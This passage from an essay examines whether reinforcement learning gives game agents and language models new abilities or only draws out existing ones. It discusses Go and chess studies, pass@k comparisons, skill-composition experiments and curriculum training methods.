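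The team then compared the quality of these first new moves with that of all other moves. Their estimates are below, in percentage points of win rate, with the other moves before AI set to zero.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | −0.09 relative to other moves, +0.50 overall | +1.11 |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

A gain of 0.60 percentage points of win rate per move is considerable. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the gains simply add up, they total about 18 points, though an opponent who has improved as much would cancel the benefit.

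The link to novelty is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The first new move in a game improved almost twice as much as other moves, but it started from a lower level and was still slightly worse afterwards. Each game has at most one, so these make up only about one in 60 of the moves studied. Their extra improvement of 0.51 points adds less than 0.01 to the average gain of about 0.61. This calculation leaves out any benefit that breaking with old patterns may have had for later moves, but the data mostly show professionals playing better throughout the opening.

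Shin and colleagues tested whether players understood the new moves or had memorized them. They removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice and still found the rise in quality. The rise also appeared in moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games no longer matched any earlier game by move 21. The same was true of replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. These last two results are more convincing than the first. Players can also memorize a program's second choice, so removing exact matches doesn't remove every move they might have copied.

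These results don't rule out a narrowing of style. If professionals used only five corner sequences, they could still combine them in 5⁴ = 625 ways across the four corners, and in many orders. Most games would soon count as new by the team's main measure, even as the corners became more alike. The rise in quality was also measured with KataGo, which is itself self-taught. Players who choose moves that such programs rate highly will score better, even where the difference hardly matters between two people. This probably explains only a small part of the increase, since KataGo is far stronger than any professional in ordinary positions. The comparison between periods also can't separate the effect of the programs from anything else that changed in professional Go around 2017.

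### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

In chess, AlphaZero also reached many familiar ideas by itself, including king safety and pawn structure, according to DeepMind (2018). Researchers led by Lisa Schut looked for unfamiliar ideas by searching AlphaZero's network for patterns that appear in its own games but not in human ones, and chose positions that illustrate them. Four grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried new positions based on the same patterns. All four did better on the new positions.

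The experiment tests understanding more directly than game records do, because the final positions were new to the players. But four people are too few to rule out that they improved through ordinary practice with an unusual kind of puzzle. The correct answer was whatever AlphaZero would play, so the scores measure how well the grandmasters learned to predict the program, not whether they won more games afterward.

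### Does this apply to a fine-tuned clone?

These examples may be weak evidence about improving a cloned policy with rewards. AlphaGo chose move 37 through search, and AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero did not start from a cloned policy. AlphaGo's original RL network beat the cloned policy in over 80% of games, but it didn't choose the moves in any of the example games.

Reinforcement learning found moves that people had dismissed even when it started from human games. The Master version of AlphaGo started this way, and Baker and Fan write that it usually followed modern joseki, the standard corner sequences, for this reason. But it departed from them in the early 3-3 invasion and in the "Magic Sword", a famously complicated family of joseki. In the Magic Sword, it often gave up access to the outside in return for territory, which most players wouldn't have considered. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's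 top professionals, later won a tournament game with this line.

Whether reinforcement learning finds new moves depends heavily on the method. In AlphaGo Zero's self-play, random noise supplies a quarter of the probability that guides each search at the current position. Silver and colleagues' settings concentrate the noise on about ten moves at a time, so each of them gets around 2.5%, however low a probability the network gave it. The search then examines those moves, and if one looks good, the network learns to play it more often.

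AlphaGo's policy network had one day of policy-gradient training, a method that is worst at finding small improvements from rare moves. Suppose the network it started from, which was trained to imitate human play, gave a good but unfashionable opening move a probability of one in 10,000, in a position that occurred in all 1.28 million games. The move would be played about 128 times. With so few games, chance alone would typically shift the measured win rate by about 4.4 percentage points, which could easily hide a real advantage of one or two points. The network could still learn some of the advantage from similar positions.

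Master is good evidence that reinforcement learning can take a network trained to imitate human play beyond human opening theory when the network learns from its own search. Silver and colleagues report that policy gradient training without search produced a stronger player, but they report no new moves.

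## Does reinforcement learning teach language models or elicit what they know?

Some researchers hope that language models will go beyond what they learned from people, as Master did in Go. A language model is also a policy. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a vast amount of mostly human text, which is a form of behavior cloning. The resulting base model is the counterpart of a game's cloned policy.

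Many developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This raises test scores substantially. Some researchers think the model learns new ways to reason. Others call the improvement elicitation, because they think the model only gets better at producing solutions that the base model could already find. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the dispute as "fundamental and unresolved".

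### 256 attempts at the same problem

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that reinforcement learning elicits what language models already know. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Most of the models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 or 32 billion weights, and the tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. In mathematics, reinforcement learning started directly from the base model. Both models in a pair got the same prompt and sampling temperature.

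Making exactly k attempts would give a noisy figure. The team instead drew n answers to each problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random k of the n include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 3 of 128 answers are correct, pass@1 is 2.3% and pass@32 is 58%.

The reinforcement learning models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the largest base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Two other published models were nearly 30 points ahead of their base models at k = 1 on AIME 2024, a hard competition for school students, but fell behind as k increased.

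An example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves each of ten problems in 10% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solves eight of them every time and the other two never. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 80% on average and the base model 10%. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solves 99.9% on average, while the trained model still solves 80%.

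Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper bound on what this kind of training can reach, but their results support a slightly weaker claim. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning algorithms and tested each resulting model on three sets of problems. In 10 of these 18 comparisons, the trained model solved more problems than the base model when given 256 attempts at each, though never by more than 1.2 points. The base model already solved 96% of one set, which left little room for a gain. Training more than doubled the share of problems solved in a single attempt but barely changed the share solved within 256 attempts.

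Longer training did narrow the model. The table follows one run that used 2,000 competition problems for training and held back 821.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
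| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems and by 3 on the new ones. The model seems to have overfit the small training set, so some of the narrowing may come from the set's size rather than from reinforcement learning.

### Were the solutions already there?

Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems given enough attempts, and the trained version solved 19, all among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model never solved.

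A base model might guess some AIME answers correctly, since they are whole numbers below 1,000. The team removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning, then read the solutions to the hardest of the rest. The base model had solved six of these that the team could judge clearly, and for five of the six, at least one of its solutions was sound. So most of the base model's rare successes were probably not lucky guesses.

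Another check was close to the improbability test that nobody has run on AlphaStar. The team measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the base model, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p over the tokens in the answer)

A low perplexity means the base model would readily have written the same text. The trained model's answers scored about as low as the base model's most typical answers. But the test covered only two problems, and an average over a whole answer can hide an important step that the base model was unlikely to write. Suppose the base model assigns a probability of 0.9 to 999 of an answer's 1,000 tokens and one in a million to the token that contains the key idea. The answer's perplexity is 1.13, compared with 1.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9.

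Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its answers varied as much as the base model's. It still did worse than the base model at large k, so the narrowing isn't just a loss of randomness.

A model of the same size trained by distillation, which means learning to imitate the written reasoning of a much stronger model, solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each got. Imitating better data therefore extended what the model could do, while reinforcement learning didn't. VPT's Minecraft clones similarly learned to make stone tools when they imitated people who were building houses.

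### Choosing among known methods

Reinforcement learning can produce a very large gain even if it only reweights old behavior. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) shows how, using an artificial arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 10 and have scrambled names.

Some problems ask for the result of a series of operations, such as starting with 7, adding 3 and multiplying by 4. Others give the result and ask for the starting number. If adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3, a solver can work backward: 3 − 1 = 2, and 2 − 3 = −1, which is 10 in arithmetic modulo 11. Researchers trained copies of a small model to imitate worked solutions that went only forward, only backward, or in a direction chosen at random. All three versions solved about 80% of short problems. The mixed version picked the right method by chance half the time and solved nearly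 all of those problems. It solved around 60% of the rest.

During reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward-only model leveled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. The mixed model passed 95% on both kinds of problem because it learned to match the method to the problem. It also made fewer errors when it used the right method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method appear in any run.

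Reinforcement learning makes the same sort of choice in the Go position where a clone plays A 70% of the time and B 30%. The arithmetic experiment also shows that the gain depends on the variety of the imitation data, because a model that has seen only one method has no other method to choose.

### Joining old skills into a new one

The best evidence that reinforcement learning teaches models new skills comes from tasks where the model knows the component skills but can't yet combine them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to predict the output of certain string functions. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the output of another, a combination that was new to the model. The model learned to combine the functions, then handled chains of more than two, and could transfer the ability to a different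 task if it knew that task's basic functions. Ordinary next-token training on the same data produced none of these abilities.

In a blog post on the same work, the team reports that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model excellent at those functions but no better at combining them. The team also thinks the pass@k argument holds only on tasks where the base model already does well.

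The objection is fair, but how likely the model was to answer correctly before training also matters for Yuan and colleagues' result. The model was rewarded only for answers it wrote itself, so to learn a combination it must have occasionally got one right near the start, perhaps because a model that knows both functions can chain them correctly by chance. If so, the starting model could already produce the combination, though very rarely, and whether it counts as a new skill depends on how rarely.

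Other studies also find that models need to train on problems that combine skills to learn to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills without any problems that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on each skill alone but almost always failed when a solution required both. On problems that needed a different strategy than the one they had practiced, their scores stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks improved the separate skills, but practice on separate skills didn't reliably help with combinations.

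*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to ordinary mathematics by linking two problems, so that the model needs the answer to one before it can start the other. A model with 4 billion weights trained on these pairs scored 69% on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on problems chosen another way. For a model with 30 billion weights, the scores were 78% and 58%. These comparisons don't show how much either model improved on its base model.

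The gains from combining skills are also uneven. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, their models solved larger puzzles and used arrangements of operations that they hadn't practiced, but they stayed weak on some deep, lopsided arrangements. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* reports that a model could pull steps out of complete worked solutions and rearrange them, and that complete solutions prepared it better than isolated steps.

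### Longer training and a little teaching

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) claims in its title that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* as evidence that long runs can do this if researchers control them carefully. The control must matter at least as much as the length, because Yue and colleagues' model could solve a narrower range of problems the longer it trained.

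Cai and colleagues identify a mechanical reason why ordinary training gets stuck. The common algorithm GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each problem and scores each answer against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If every answer is wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is 0, so the problem teaches the model nothing. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. A group of G answers then contains both a success and a failure with probability

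1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight attempts includes both a success and a failure 99% of the time when p is one half, but only 0.8% of the time when p is one in a thousand. Without that mix, comparing the attempts gives no training signal, so the problems that would extend the model's abilities almost never produce one.

Their remedy has three steps, which they repeat three times. They sample each training problem up to 256 times to find those the model barely solves or just fails to solve. They have a teacher model write solutions to 20 to 43 of these and train the model to imitate them. Then they run GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models and three mathematics tests, this method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

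This is good evidence that the combination works better than plain reinforcement learning, but only weak evidence about what reinforcement learning does alone. Before each round of rewards, the model had just imitated solutions to problems it couldn't solve, so its chances of success were already different from the base model's. Cai and colleagues don't report results for a model trained on the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so the two contributions can't be separated.

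Their base models also look weak. In their tests, Qwen2.5-7B solves 17.7% of MATH500 problems on one attempt, compared with 34.5% in Yue and colleagues' tests. If the test set-up caused some of the base model's failures, training may have fixed those without extending its reasoning. The average for plain reinforcement learning also hides large differences. The method lowered pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4% for a LLaMA model, but raised it on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7% for Qwen3-8B, which was more than the curriculum achieved there.

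### What the model can do before training

Qu argues that the two camps have been studying models in different states. The states differ in how often the model already produces a complete correct solution and whether it can carry out each step separately. If it can do both, reinforcement learning amplifies what it can already do. If it knows the steps but almost never completes a solution, the problem is combining them. If it lacks some of the steps, it has to learn them first, probably from examples.

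Qu tested this with the two string operations described earlier. The table gives the results for one of the three models, Qwen3-1.7B, with both success rates measured on problems not used in training.

| Imitation training | pass@1 before | pass@64 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
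| Both, plus 100 worked chains | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Both, plus 300 worked chains | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100% |

A hundred examples gave this model a few successes, and reinforcement learning then multiplied them.

In the third row, reinforcement learning raised pass@64 by 30 points, which would count as an expanded range under Yue and colleagues' test. But a solution that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has a pass@256 of only 23%, and making it common would bring that close to 100% without adding any new ability. A rise at large k is therefore weaker evidence of a new skill than it seems, unless the base model has had about as many attempts as it would get during training.

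Qu's account fits most of the studies above. Yue and colleagues mainly tested problems that the base model could solve given enough attempts, and they saw amplification. Yuan and colleagues supplied the parts but withheld the combinations. In *OMEGA*, training never rewarded a combination. The account is still partly a relabeling, as Qu half concedes by saying that measuring the separate steps hasn't yet been shown to predict anything beyond what complete solutions predict. It also has no principled rule for where one state ends and the next begins, and the experiments used small models on a toy task.

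Qu reports that Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models partway through pretraining and raised their success rates both on a single attempt and over many attempts, whereas supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning mostly made models more likely to give correct answers they could already produce. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models of up to 8 billion weights barely beat guessing on a very simple question that requires linking two stated facts. Allen-Zhu warns that a skill missing after pretraining can be hard to add later and recommends including reasoning examples early.

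### Where the game results fit

Researchers on both sides cite games. Yue and colleagues write that agents in "traditional RL" settings such as Atari and Go "often autonomously discover new strategies", and contrast this with language models. They suggest that the two differ because language has a far larger space of possible actions, and because a language model starts from a pretrained policy that keeps it near familiar answers, while game agents often start from scratch. In a blog post, Yuan and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which "was trained from scratch but ended up beating human experts".

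AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero had no imitation stage, so their results are little evidence of what reinforcement learning adds after imitation. AlphaGo's policy network, AlphaStar, VPT and the NetHack agents are closer to language models because they were first trained by imitation. The size of the action space is a doubtful explanation for the difference between game agents and language models, since AlphaStar gained over 2,000 rating points through reinforcement learning in a game with about 10^26 possible actions per step.

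AlphaGo's policy network is the closest match to Yue and colleagues' result. It beat the clone it started from when each sampled a single move per turn, but the clone guided the search better. A search tries many candidate moves and keeps the best, much as pass@256 counts a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts succeeds. In both cases, reinforcement learning improved the single attempt but made the policy less useful as a source of alternatives. VPT's diamond hunter, which ranked below its own clones on a wider set of Minecraft tasks, resembles the trained model that could no longer solve four AIME problems. The NetHack clone's hidden skill at Sokoban is more direct evidence for elicitation.

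VPT is also the closest match to the composition studies. The early-game clone never made an iron pickaxe, but an agent that started from it learned to. The agent that started from random weights is like Qu's model with one operation, since neither could reach a reward. VPT's house-building clone played better than the early-game clone but was a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. Qu summarizes a similar finding from Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), that language models with higher scores after supervised training can end up weaker after identical reinforcement learning.

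Master and AlphaGo Zero went furthest beyond human play. Their method looks more like distillation than like the training that Yue and colleagues studied, because the network learned to imitate the results of its own search. A language model that learns only from its own sampled answers has no search results to imitate.

In StarCraft II and NetHack, a KL penalty protected the clone's skills and made reinforcement learning far more effective. That benefit didn't carry over when Yue and colleagues added a small KL penalty to one language model run, which got a similar pass@1 and a much lower pass@128. A single setting can't show why, but it is a reason not to assume that remedies from games will work in language models.

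### Four reasons for caution

Game agents usually train for much longer on a single task than language models do. Yue and colleagues' longest run in the table had 450 steps, each with 128 problems and 8 answers per problem, for about 461,000 answers. Spread over 2,000 problems, that is about 230 attempts at each, fewer than the 256 that the base model got in the test. The run was therefore unlikely to find a solution to a particular problem that the test would miss, though the model could still learn something from one problem that helps with another. VPT attempted to make a diamond pickaxe more than a million times. A language model might behave more like VPT if it trained for as long on a narrow family of problems, but perhaps not if the same amount of training were spread over many subjects.

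Self-play also matches the difficulty of practice to the agent's skill, which a fixed set of problems doesn't do. An agent that plays copies of itself wins about half its games at every stage, and Cai and colleagues' formula gives the strongest signal at that win rate. A hard mathematics problem doesn't get easier when the model is weak. Choosing problems by difficulty, as Cai and colleagues do, partly makes up for this, but somebody has to supply problems at every level.

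The rewards in games are fairly similar to those in mathematics and programming. The rules of Go settle who has won, and a program can check a numerical answer or run code against tests. But a correct answer can follow from bad reasoning, just as a phantom crafting table can earn a Minecraft reward. The rewards differ more outside mathematics and programming, where most of what people ask language models to do cannot be checked exactly. Neither the game results nor these language-model experiments provide much evidence about such tasks.

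A base model starts from a much broader policy than any game clone. Its training text includes many methods for the same kind of problem, so reinforcement learning has more to select from and a better chance that some rare attempt succeeds. Reinforcement learning should therefore be closer to elicitation in language models than in VPT, whose clone had to produce long, exact sequences of mouse and key presses. A finding that a game agent learned something new can't simply be transferred to a language model, because the base model may already do the equivalent once in a few hundred attempts.

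### The mathematical results of 2026

Frontier models have since produced mathematical results far beyond anything in these experiments, which mostly used models with fewer than 32 billion weights. The new results alone don't show that reinforcement learning taught the models new skills, because the systems also went through pretraining and supervised training, and often relied on a long search with outside tools. Measuring what reinforcement learning added would require testing the same model from just before that stage, with the same tools and a similar number of attempts at the same problems. No developer appears to have published such a comparison for the models behind these results.

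The test wouldn't need new methods. A developer that kept the earlier version could run it on problems the final model has solved, and report how many attempts it made on each and whether it succeeded. If it solved most of them within a few thousand attempts, elicitation would be the better description even for frontier models. If it solved none of them, researchers would still have to check, as Qu did, whether it could carry out the separate steps.
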